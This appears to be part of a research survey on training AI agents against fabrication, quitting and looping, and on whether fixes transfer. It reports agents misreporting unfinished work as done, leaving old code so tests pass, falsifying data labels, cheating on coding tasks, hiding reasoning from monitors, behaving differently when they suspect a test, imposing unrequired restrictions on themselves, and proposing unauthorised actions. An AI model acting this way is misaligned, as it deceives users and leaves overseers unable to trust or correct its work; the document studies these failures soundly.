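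DPO helped far more than the rule, but the task reward fell by 0.11, about half of what reinforcement learning had gained. The model still fabricated more often than it had before reinforcement learning. The test was also favourable, because it used the same situation as the first kind of training pair. The requests needed only one step, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its server failed sixty steps into a session.

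One DPO run on one small model can't establish that reducing this kind of fabrication "unavoidably degrades utility", as Yin and colleagues conclude. They suspect the model became too cautious, which is plausible, but a single reward figure doesn't show whether it stopped calling tools or called them badly. Different preference pairs, or a different balance between the two kinds, might have reduced utility less.

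### A separate report on the agent's own conduct

When a single reward covers the whole answer, training has to trade honesty off against everything else the trainer wants. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this trade-off. After the model answers, it receives a system message requesting a second output, the confession, in which it must list the instructions it was supposed to follow, assess whether it followed each one, and mention anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

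In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as though it had counted. In the confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

In the scores used above, an agent whose invented trend gets past the grader keeps its 1 point and can earn more by confessing. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted on the blog of software developer Simon Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model collects a reward for turning itself in. But this reward doesn't reduce the agent's incentive to fabricate. OpenAI says that confessions expose bad behaviour but don't prevent it, so a person or some part of the harness has to read the confession before relying on the trend.

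OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, invented facts and broken instructions. These tests differed from the training data, so the results are stronger evidence of transfer than most of those above. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. If it broke instructions in 40% of cases, it failed to confess about one violation in nine, but if it broke them in 10%, it failed to confess nearly half. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to detect its mistake.

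That explanation fits the website example from Zhao and colleagues. GPT-5 wrote its pages in the wrong folder for many steps without detecting the mistake, so a confession at that point would have been honest but mistaken.

The grader of the confession can make mistakes too, so a model might learn to deceive both graders. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak grader for the answer and an equally weak one for the confession. The model learned to exploit the answer grader, and its answers scored better with that grader but worse with a stronger one. But its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI argues that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a consistent false account. That may be less true of a model that is very good at inventing such accounts, and OpenAI describes the work as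 a small-scale proof of concept.

*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* warns that confessions could lose their value if developers used them to train away bad behaviour. An agent that loses the point it earned for the invented trend whenever it confesses has the same reason to keep quiet as before.

### Work that is hard to check

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what happens when graders can't easily tell good work from bad. Its author, a Redwood researcher, had used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large, difficult projects, often unsupervised for long stretches. The agents frequently claimed that incomplete work was finished and played down what had gone wrong.

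One agent ran a script to set up new machines, got errors showing that it had failed, and reported that the job was done. Another had to convert a program to asynchronous code, in which one part can continue while another waits. It wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code, and the agent said it had kept that code to preserve compatibility.

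The author had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct, obviously intentional lies. Most of the trouble came from omissions and flattering descriptions, which a check for invented numbers would miss. But some of it was fabrication in the sense used here, because agents cited nonexistent time constraints as a reason to stop early.

When asked directly whether they had completed the instructions, the agents typically admitted at once that they had not. This supports the idea behind confessions, since the agents could often give an accurate account even when they had left it out of their reports. The author also set up the harness so that an agent could stop only after writing a fixed sentence saying that it had finished the whole checklist, and agents sometimes wrote the sentence when it was false. Unlike a confession, this sentence let the agent end the session, which gave it a reason to write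 the sentence even when it was false. OpenAI's design keeps the confession separate from the task reward to remove that kind of motive.

Adding a second agent as a reviewer helped, but the first agent's write-up often misled it. Reviewers missed cheating much more often when the prompt didn't tell them what kind to look for. A run that cheated could also get a better review than an honest one, because it looked more successful. A trainer who used such reviewers as graders would catch few fabrications and would be least likely to catch the most persuasive ones.

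Redwood Research's author suspects that the habit arose from poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. This explanation fits the arithmetic, but it rests on one person's experience with models that Anthropic has since replaced, and no training experiment tested it. He also warns that his tasks were unusually likely to provoke the behaviour. He expected easily noticed forms of it to improve fairly quickly, and gave a 70% chance that it would become much less of a problem on comparable tasks within a year. He thought it very likely to persist on work where even experts disagree about quality.

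### Honesty in the newest models

Part of that forecast already looks right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports large improvements over GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, on simple honesty tests and smaller improvements in realistic work.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Fails to mention that the search tool is unavailable | 77.8% | 1.6% |
| Falsifies data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
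| Minor misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

In the first test, the model has no working search tool and gets a question that would normally require a search. The main part of the card reports a tenfold improvement. OpenAI then revised the test, and the figures in the table, which come from a later appendix, imply a nearly fiftyfold improvement. On coding tasks chosen to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instruction against deception that it normally adds in its own products.

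Sol's 77.8% is striking because a year earlier OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools and reported a deception rate of 11%. The newer test is different because it counts a correct answer as a failure if the model doesn't mention the missing tool, so the figures don't prove a regression. But they show that a later OpenAI model could still fail badly in a situation the company had once trained a model to handle.

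Apollo Research ran the second test, which is closer to inventing results in a research project. Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When answering some follow-up questions, Astra repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Astra produced no false labels in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do.

For the last two rows, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past sessions and had each model continue from the same point, with another model simulating the tools. The flags cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and overclaiming success is among the common minor ones. Minor flags fell by 30%, a modest change compared with the result on the broken search tool. OpenAI lists deception and concealed uncertainty among the categories that declined.

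Long sessions don't seem to undo the improvement, at least in a simple test. OpenAI also used a simulated clock and told Astra it had anywhere from four minutes to a year for the task. Astra failed to mention the broken search tool in 2.5% to 3.3% of cases, slightly more often than without the clock. But giving Astra a large time budget doesn't test how it behaves after a long and frustrating history.

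OpenAI says that it built several of the card's tests after Astra's training and that some situations were outside the training data. The tests it identifies as later additions measure whether Astra obeys restrictions, and they don't include these two honesty tests. Astra's training also changed in many ways at once, including its data mix and the grading in reinforcement learning, so the card can't show which change made it more honest.

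Anthropic's models have improved too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), describes a test in which prompts call for a tool that the model lacks. Mythos Preview invented nothing in 84.8% of cases, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6. According to *Section 4a* of the same summary, Mythos Preview cheated 37.5% of the time on impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. A prompt against cheating lowered those rates to 20% and 37.5%. Redwood Research's author found the 20% alarming, since Anthropic was presumably trying to reduce cheating.

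Anthropic reports markedly less hallucination in the later Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but the failures have not disappeared. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists examples from that model's system card. In one, the model said it was watching pull requests (proposed code changes) when it wasn't. In another, it fabricated a check of which model had produced a transcript. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties, but this is a broad judgement and doesn't measure how often the model makes false reports.

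### Fewer fabrications, or better hidden ones?

A trainer can penalise only the fabrications that the grader catches. Suppose the grader catches 80% of crude fabrications, such as a file of invented temperatures, and 30% of subtle ones, such as a misleading account of a check that never happened. If an undetected fabrication earns 1 point, a detected one loses 1 and admitting failure gets 0, crude fabrications average −0.6 points and subtle ones average 0.4. Training would then discourage crude fabrications but encourage subtle ones, and the grader would detect fewer fabrications overall. *GPT-5s Are Alive* makes the same argument about flattery, saying that penalising obvious flattery could leave a model that flatters people without their noticing.

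There are hints of this in OpenAI's results. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 in nearly every category of real use. The exception was leaving out sources that the system prompt required, although often there were no relevant sources to cite. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking added tests for two deceptive behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid citing sources. A developer who tracked only the original tests would have missed that behaviour. But new tests also turn up old behaviours that nobody had looked for, so finding these two doesn't show that the training caused them.

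For GPT-5, the evidence is mostly against the objection. If the model had learned to conceal its deception, its reasoning should have become less useful to a monitor. In tests that OpenAI added to the GPT-5 card in April 2026, GPT-5's reasoning was on average more informative than o3's, and GPT-5 was about as bad as o3 at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning. Better concealment therefore probably doesn't explain the drop in flagged responses from 4.8% to 2.1%. The experiment with weak graders also counts against the objection, but only for the confession, because the model did get better at fooling the grader that scored its answers.

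Astra is harder to monitor because its reasoning is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information, and it can control that reasoning much better. In one test, it wrote less when told about a monitor, and sometimes escaped detection as a result. Honesty training may not be the cause. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, and it found that the change accompanied a growing ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning down.

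A model could pass the broken-search test by recognising that it is being tested, though not by hiding its reasoning, because the test measures only whether the model admits the problem in its final message. In Apollo's evaluation, Astra wrote that it might be under evaluation in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. At the next setting down, the rate was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* likewise argues that Astra could pass many of the published tests without being better aligned.

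In the simulated coding work, OpenAI removed every task in which either model had written that it might be in a test, and Astra still received 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check covers only suspicions the models wrote down. According to *Section 4a*'s summary, Anthropic examined Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity and found occasional reasoning about how a grader would score the work, including attempts to obscure it, that never appeared in the model's written reasoning. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same concern about Opus 4.8, and adds that the evaluators came largely from the same model family and might share its blind spots.

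Roitman proposes checking reports against tool logs, which avoids relying on what a model writes about itself. This would catch the agent that reported a successful set-up after the script had failed, but it would be much less effective against an agent that ran a weak check and described it as thorough.

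## Training an agent not to give up, and when to stop

An agent that admits it couldn't get the temperature records is being honest, but it has still let its user down if it could have got them from the mirror. Honesty training doesn't teach it to look harder. Rewarding it for admitting failure can even teach it to stop looking, and training it only to keep sessions short can accidentally do the same.

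### How a length penalty rewards quitting

Long sessions are expensive, so trainers sometimes subtract points for each step or token. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train small open models to fix bugs in software projects, with up to 100 turns per session, where a turn is one reply from the model and the result of its tool call. A session scores 1 if the project's tests come out right afterwards and 0 if they don't. They explain that if the penalty grows with the share of the budget used, an agent that quits after two turns can outscore one that works honestly for a hundred turns and fails.

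Suppose that using the whole budget costs 0.2 points, a figure made up for this example:

| Session | Score from tests | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug in 60 turns | 1 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Stops after 2 turns | 0 | 0.004 | −0.004 |
| Fails after 100 turns | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Success is still by far the best outcome, but the agent can't be sure of it in advance. An attempt that takes all hundred turns and succeeds with probability p averages p − 0.2 points. That beats quitting only if p is above 19.6%, so the agent scores better by quitting on harder tasks where p is lower.

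Comparing sessions in groups makes this worse. Liu and colleagues run each task eight times and subtract the group's average from each score. Without a length penalty, eight failures all score 0, and the trainer discards the group because it contains nothing to learn from. With the penalty, if seven sessions fail after a hundred turns and one quits after two, the average is about −0.18. The session that quit is then 0.17 points above average and the others are 0.02 below, so the agent learns to quit.

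*Arctic-SWE* responds by overriding the score when a session ends in certain ways:

| How the session ends | Score |
|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | −1 |
| Submission without the exact required command | −1 |
| Reply cut off partway through | −1 |
| Degenerate repetition (detectors switched off in the main run) | −1 |
| Turn, token or time limit reached | From the tests, normally 0 |
| Normal submission | 0 or 1, from the tests |

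The reasoning is that a malformed call on turn three doesn't show whether the model can fix the bug, whereas an agent that runs out of turns has made a real attempt, and penalising it further would discourage exploration. If the two-turn session in the example ended in a cut-off reply, it would now score −1, which is 0.7 points below the group's average, and the long failures would be 0.1 above the average.

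The override doesn't prevent the easiest way of giving up, though. An agent that uses the correct command to submit an untouched project after two turns still gets 0 from the tests and −0.004 in total. A trainer could fix this by subtracting the length penalty only from successful sessions. The eight failures would then tie at 0 again, and any chance of success would make trying worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues left the length penalty out of their main run, so that run doesn't test the override. They tried length penalties in earlier comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs. The average success rate fell from 51.9% to 45.4% with a penalty, and to 42.6% when the penalty also covered the model's own output. Accuracy peaked at 60.0%, then collapsed to 20.3% within a hundred updates. An agent learning to quit could produce such a collapse, but Liu and colleagues don't identify the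 cause, and each setting had only one training run.

### Learning persistence from longer examples

Supervised fine-tuning can also affect how soon an agent gives up. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate about 59,400 command-line sessions by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2. They made four versions, each trained on only the opening part of the same sessions, up to roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens (4K to 16K).

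The cutoff matters because the stronger model often deals with its earlier mistakes late in a session. With a 4K cutoff, the student trains on the endings of short sessions only, so it gets few examples of an agent recovering from mistakes.

Dang and colleagues tested each version on Terminal-Bench, with eight attempts per task:

| | 4K | 8K | 12K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
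| Successes after at least one error | 61 | 72 | 82 | 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

They conclude that the agent persists too little at 4K, about the right amount at 12K and too much at 16K. Going from 12K to 16K brought no extra successes, but the average successful session grew from 10.8 to 12.7 rounds.

The clearest case of too little persistence is a task to modernise an old Fortran build. The build has to fail before the agent can repair it, so the agent can only succeed by recovering from an error. It succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts at 4K, 3 at both 8K and 12K, and 7 at 16K. On another task, writing a program that collects data from a web page, the 4K agent sometimes saw that the output was wrong but judged it acceptable.

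The evidence for too much persistence is weaker. On `vim-terminal-task`, for example, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts, averaging 13.0 rounds, and the 16K agent in 3 of 8, averaging 23.1. That fits the theory, but Dang and colleagues treat a difference of one or two successes as noise. The results at the other two cutoffs don't fit the theory well either. The 12K agent, supposedly the best balanced, solved the task once, and the 4K agent had the longest runs, averaging 28.3 rounds.

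The failed sessions on the web task are more persuasive because they show how persistence does harm. At 16K, the agent often had a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw, and then either kept correcting it or introduced a new error that broke the program. It succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts at 16K, compared with 8 of 8 at 8K.

The choice of examples matters as well as their length. Dang and colleagues also trained the 8K model further, up to 16K, on selected long sessions. The agent still solved the Fortran task 7 times out of 8 when trained on the 75% of continuations to which the 8K model assigned the highest probability, but only once when trained on the least probable 75%, even though the two selections overlapped heavily. Training only on completed sessions probably also gave the agent few examples of giving up when it should.

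How persistent an agent should be therefore depends on the task. An agent repairing a build should expect errors and carry on, while one with a working program should usually leave it alone. A training cutoff applies to both, so the agent still has to judge during the session whether more effort is likely to help.

### Restrictions the agent imposes on itself

An agent may also stop because it believes in a rule that doesn't exist. *OptionWorld* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems as personal assistants in eight simulated worlds, each lasting 60 days. Each world contains 24 matters that the assistant has to notice and deal with in time, such as an insurer listing a premium as unpaid when the bank has a receipt for it. Over three runs, the six systems failed on 2,096 of 3,456 occasions. Excluding failures that came only from ordinary limits, such as quotas, left 1,936. In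 18.9% of these, the main problem was that the assistant had imposed a restriction on itself that the task didn't require.

In one run, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max requested a rent review on day 19. The request was rejected because the evidence didn't match the specified procedure. Qwen guessed that another record was missing and saved a note to "retry after a companion entry". On day 24, it reported that it was not retrying because no such entry had arrived, though nobody had asked for one. Qwen had saved a guess in its notes and later treated it as a fact, as happened with o3's placeholder data in the AI Village.

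Self-restriction accounted for 29.8% of Qwen's classified failures (about 97 cases) and 2.4% of GPT-6 Astra's (about 5). Astra ran in a different harness, and 39% of its failures lacked enough evidence to classify, so its true figure may be higher.

A further 21.3% of the failures came from not taking an available action, or not adjusting one that didn't work. In some cases, the agent seems to have simply given up. On day 10, Google's Gemini tried to ask a contact about two overlapping appointments, but the contact was unavailable. By day 15 the contact was back and a week remained before the deadline, but Gemini never tried again.

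Telling an agent to persist may not help if it falsely believes it should wait, but correcting that belief can help a great deal. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max a note that wrongly forbade it to contact anyone about a problem. They left the note unchanged, reworded it, or corrected it to let the assistant ask questions but not make commitments.

| Note given to the assistant | Trials with a permitted inquiry |
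|---|---|
| False ban, unchanged | 5 of 60 |
| False ban, reworded | 8 of 60 |
| Corrected note | 60 of 60 |

In 360 control trials where contact really was forbidden, the assistant never attempted it, so it had not simply become bolder. But the researchers wrote both the false note and the correction, so the experiment shows how much a false restriction can hinder an agent, not how an agent would discover its own mistake. It also measured only whether the assistant made the inquiry, not whether it solved the problem.

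Reminders helped less in two other stalled cases, though there were very few tries. A general instruction to review unfinished work restarted neither case in three tries each. A more specific instruction that mentioned following up, retrying and trying another permitted approach restarted each case once. One then succeeded. In the other, the assistant sent its inquiry on day 22, the day of the deadline, and carried out the agreed solution on day 27.

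### Wrapping up as the context fills

Agents can also misjudge how much of their context window is left. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up its work too early, and Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, saw the same behaviour. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) calls it "context anxiety". The model took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete when it estimated that its context window was nearly full, even when it had plenty of room. It consistently underestimated how many tokens remained, giving very precise but wrong estimates.

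Cognition first tried to correct this with the prompt. A reminder at the start wasn't enough, so the engineers added another at the end. They had more success when they switched on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but capped each session at 200,000 tokens. The model then behaved normally, because it always appeared to have plenty of space.

Like the corrected note in *OptionWorld*, the larger window removed the false reason for stopping, whereas the reminders were instructions to continue despite it. Cognition's account is based on practice, and it gives no figures comparing the two approaches.

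Later models seem to have improved in this respect, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's harness. More recently, Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* advertises that Cognition trusts Claude Fable 5 to work through the night, though a customer story is weak evidence. Models after Sonnet 4.5 still stopped early for other reasons, including the invented time limits that the Redwood researcher saw.

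### Letting an agent stop

If the mirror needs a password that nobody gave the agent and there is no third source, every further step is wasted. In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to end such sessions sooner without training. One adds a prompt instruction that allows the agent to exit. The other uses a checker, which is the same model with a different prompt, to read the session after every step and decide whether to end it. They also combined the two, so that the agent had to confirm the checker's decision.

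They count the steps an agent wastes as follows:

redundant steps = total steps − step at which the agent last reached a new subgoal

If the temperature agent last made progress at step 12 and stopped at step 40, it wasted 28 steps. The harm from stopping too soon is the loss of progress compared with a run that had no early exit:

progress degradation = max(progress without early exit − progress with it, 0)

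Progress is the share of subgoals reached. The degradation formula ignores gains, so chance drops in progress between two runs count as harm. On simulated household tasks, Llama 3.1 70B reached more subgoals with the combined method than without early exit (84.0% against 81.1%), yet its average degradation was 5.8 points. The table below gives success rates, which are easier to interpret, with the average number of steps in brackets.

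| Model and tasks | No early exit | Exit instruction | Checker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, household | 76.1% (19.0) | 61.2% (13.8) | 70.2% (13.4) | 80.6% (17.0) |
| Mistral 24B, household | 58.2% (25.9) | 31.3% (17.4) | 57.5% (20.5) | 57.5% (25.7) |
| Mistral 24B, science experiments | 15.6% (36.9) | 11.1% (31.7) | 3.3% (9.5) | 12.2% (35.2) |

Lu and colleagues describe the losses as minor, but that is true only if the developer picks the right method for each model and set of tasks. The exit instruction nearly halved Mistral's success on the household tasks. The checker did almost no harm there, but on the science experiments it ended sessions after 9.5 steps on average and lost most of the successes. Stopping only when both methods signaled an exit was usually safer, but it saved Mistral almost no steps on the household tasks.

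These models are old, and newer ones may be better at judging when to stop. They may still not be good at it, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually failed to recognise lock-in when Zhao and colleagues tested it.

A mistaken exit does less damage if it isn't final. Lu and colleagues also had a stronger agent take over after the first one stopped, and report better results for the same total number of steps. If the cheaper first agent stops a little too soon, the stronger one may still find what it missed.

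### How many attempts are enough

A cap on recovery attempts, such as Roitman's limit of three retries, is simpler than a checker. But the right number depends on how likely a solution is to exist.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the temperature records are available somewhere else. If they are, each new idea has a 30% chance of finding them. Finding them is worth 1 point, and each attempt costs 0.05. (These numbers are also invented.) Every failure makes it less likely that there is anything to find. With q for the initial chance that another source exists, r for the chance that one attempt finds it, and k for the number of failures so far, the remaining chance is:

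q(1 − r)^k / [q(1 − r)^k + 1 − q]

Multiplying this by r gives the expected gain from one more attempt, which is worth making as long as the gain exceeds the cost.

| Failed attempts | Chance that another source exists | Expected gain from the next attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.150 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.099 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.058 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.043 |

The agent should stop after five failures, when the expected gain falls below 0.05. If it started 90% sure that another source existed, perhaps because the README mentioned a mirror, it should make eleven attempts. A cap of three attempts would be too low in both cases.

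The calculation assumes that each attempt is a new idea. Fourteen identical requests to a dead server are closer to one attempt than to fourteen, so a sensible cap would count different approaches. The calculation also depends on the agent's initial estimate. An agent that has concluded that no other source exists will stop at once, however high the cap is.

### Asking a person

Sometimes the agent needs something that only a person can supply, such as a password or a decision. If the agent asks for the locked mirror's password, the user loses a minute, while guessing could use up the rest of the session. Agents can also ask too often, as some developers in Tang and colleagues' study complained.

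*OptionWorld* contains a good example of an agent that refers a question to someone else and keeps working on the task. GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek's V4 Pro both noticed that two records gave conflicting requirements for someone's weekly availability. V4 Pro saved a note about the conflict and waited for the person responsible for the records to become available. Astra left that person to decide which record was right, but in the meantime it got the user's authorisation and submitted a request that protected the user's position.

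It also matters whom the agent asks, and for what. In two runs of a mortgage task, DeepSeek had to stop a bank from collecting a full payment after a hardship letter had paused it. In the successful run, it asked the responsible office to apply the pause. In the failed run, it proposed treating the letter as final and pausing the payment on its own, as though someone had already settled the disagreement. A persistent agent can exceed its instructions, so an agent told to keep going also needs to know which steps require permission.

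## Whether a fix carries over to new tasks

An agent that has learned to find a mirror when a weather archive goes down may still give up when a compiler fails. Developers can't train on every obstacle their agents will meet, so a narrow fix is far more useful if it transfers, meaning that it also works on tasks, tools or harnesses they didn't use to develop it. Researchers often report that a fix "generalises", but the tests they base this on vary greatly in difficulty.

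### Grades of transfer

Suppose a developer has trained the temperature agent to go back to the README and use the mirror when a download fails. Five things about the next job could be new:

| What is new | Example | What success would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The instance | Another station's records, same archive and mirror | The agent hasn't just memorised its training sessions | Whether it learned anything beyond this archive |
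| The task | Census tables, fetched with the same download command | It looks for a second source of any data | Whether it depends on one tool's error messages |
| The tools or harness | A web browser instead of the download command | It recognises the failure in another form | Whether it can deal with anything except missing data |
| The kind of work | A compiler that fails, or a flight that is full | It looks for another permitted way forward in general | Whether the habit lasts |
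| The length of the session | The same failure at step 200, after several compactions | The habit survives a long and frustrating history | Whether it holds on other work at that length |

Each of the first four rows is harder than the one before. Session length is independent of that order, because a long session can involve a familiar or an unfamiliar task.

A transfer test is informative only if the failure can occur in it. For example, a test of whether an agent invents records when a server is down must include a broken server. The developer also has to run the untrained model on the same test, since it might behave just as well. An agent trained not to give up may keep trying on a new task but fail because it doesn't understand the compiler, so the developer should count how often it gives up separately from how often it succeeds.

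It also matters whether researchers moved a trained model to a new setting or repeated the training there. *DeLoop* moved a model trained on coding puzzles to web research, where it looped less. Repeating the training shows other developers that the training method works in more than one setting, but it is little evidence of how a finished agent will behave on an unfamiliar task. Similarly, prompt guidance that works for one model may not work for another, as Nemotron's results with the file written for Qwen show.

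### Why safe behaviour might not transfer

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that poor transfer isn't only a fault of current training methods. Their argument has four premises:

1. Users give agents tasks that were not in the training data, so an agent has to extend what it learned on some tasks to others.
2. What it has to learn is a mapping from each task to the right way of acting on it.
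3. Such a mapping is harder to extend if a small change in the task calls for a large change in behaviour.
4. Safe behaviour changes more from task to task than behaviour that merely gets the job done.

If all four premises are true, an agent can be perfectly safe on its training tasks and still unsafe on new ones, and more practice on the same tasks won't help much. The temperature case makes the fourth premise plausible. Downloading a file works in much the same way for every station, but the right response to a failed download depends on what else is available. The agent might need to use a mirror, ask the user, or admit that the download failed.

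For the third premise, Slutzky and colleagues measure how sharply a mapping f can change with its Lipschitz constant:

Lip(f) = the largest possible value of ‖f(Q₁) − f(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

Q₁ and Q₂ are two tasks, and the double bars measure size. With a constant of 2, tasks 0.1 apart call for behaviours at most 0.2 apart. With a constant of 200, the behaviours could be 20 apart, so the right behaviour for one task is a poor guide to the right behaviour for the other. The paper relies on earlier work for the link between this constant and the difficulty of generalising.

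It proves the fourth premise for one simple kind of problem, linear-quadratic control, where an agent steers a system that moves like this:

x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

Here x is the system's state, u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance, such as a gust of wind. A, B and D are fixed matrices. At each step the agent receives the reward −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, so it loses points for drifting away from zero and for using large actions. The matrix Q sets how much each kind of drift matters, and Q is the task. An ordinary controller maximises the expected reward. A safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbances of a given total size. Theorem 1 compares how sharply the two controllers, written K, change with the task:

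Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / [‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)] × Lip(K_ordinary)

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and reflects how well the extreme values of A, B and R line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the factor in front is 1/(6‖A‖). This factor is about 17 when ‖A‖ is 0.01 and 0.67 when ‖A‖ is 0.25. The theorem's conditions don't allow ‖A‖ to be much larger than 0.25 here. A factor below 1 doesn't guarantee that the safe controller is more sensitive.

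‖A‖ limits how much of the state carries over to the next step if the agent does nothing. The guarantee is therefore strongest for systems that settle almost by themselves, where the ordinary controller hardly has to change with the task. An agent's mistake at step 7 doesn't fade on its own in that way. The simulations support the argument better, because the estimated ratio stayed above 1 even when the theorem's conditions failed.

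### From drones to customer records

Slutzky and colleagues also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one, then measured how far each agent's actions were from its teacher's. These errors can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-quadratic control | Ordinary | 1.4 | 33.8 |
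| | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.3 | 24.8 |
| | Avoids forbidden regions | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194.2 |
| Language model handling customer records | Ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |

Only the last setting has an agent of the kind discussed here. A one-billion-parameter Llama model learned to operate customer-management software by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe teacher had extra rules in its prompt, such as to tell the user before saving personal information and to warn about invalid email addresses. The student's error was 57% higher on new tasks than in training when it imitated the safe teacher, and 7% higher when it imitated the ordinary one.

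That difference is real, but it is much smaller than the gap in the control problem, where the safe agent's error on new tasks was more than a hundred times the ordinary agent's. The measure is also an indirect one for safety, since it records the student's distance from the teacher, not how often the student did something unsafe. All the agents learned by imitation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which tries things for itself, might learn something that transfers better.

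### Does the argument cover the three failures?

Slutzky and colleagues use "safe" in two senses. An agent must avoid forbidden states it knows about, and it must limit the damage when something goes wrong. The second sense covers a dead server. The right response differs from job to job, so their argument applies best to surrender.

It applies less well to loops. A program can recognise a repeated call with an unchanged result whether the agent is fetching temperatures or booking flights, but what the agent should do instead depends on the task. Training against loops should therefore reduce repetition on unfamiliar tasks more reliably than it helps the agent finish them, and *DeLoop* found roughly this.

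Fabrication falls somewhere in between. The honest response, such as "I couldn't get the records," is much the same on almost any task. But the agent has to notice that it lacks a basis for its claim, which could mean checking a server's reply in one job and remembering whether it ran a test in another. This is an inference from the definitions, since the paper tested none of the three failures.

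### Learning in two domains, improving in eight

The best evidence for transfer in command-line agents comes from *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish skills, such as writing a valid search command, from behaviours that span several steps, such as checking a result before finishing or dropping an approach that isn't working. They hypothesise that a model gets its skills mainly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, while reinforcement learning teaches it when to use them. If so, a behaviour learned on one kind of task could help on any other for which the model already has the skills.

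To test this, they used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, on tasks from eight, six, four and two domains. The smallest set had about 800 tasks, all in debugging or system administration. They tested each version on about 300 held-out tasks from all eight domains.

| Domain | Before | Trained on 2 domains | Trained on all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging (in both training sets) | 43.5% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
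| Systems (in both training sets) | 26.2% | 46.4% | 52.4% |
| Building software | 34.4% | 45.9% | 42.6% |
| Data | 29.2% | 47.7% | 56.9% |
| Graphs | 28.1% | 53.1% | 68.8% |
| Numerical work | 45.5% | 57.6% | 69.7% |
| Security | 21.9% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Text | 44.4% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| All tasks | 32.3% | 49.2% | 53.9% |

The agent trained on two domains improved in all six of the others, and in some of them it improved more than in the two it had trained on. Training on four domains gave the same overall result as training on all eight (53.6%). The domains average fewer than 40 test tasks each, so the results for individual domains are noisy, but noise is unlikely to explain the overall gain of 17 points. Yao and colleagues also tracked six behaviours, which changed in the untrained domains as well.

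On the scale above, this is transfer to new tasks with the same tools. Every task came from the same synthetic collection, and the agent always worked at a command line. The paper reports that its method works across harnesses and model families, but the researchers tested this by training new models in the other harness, not by moving a trained agent from one harness to another.

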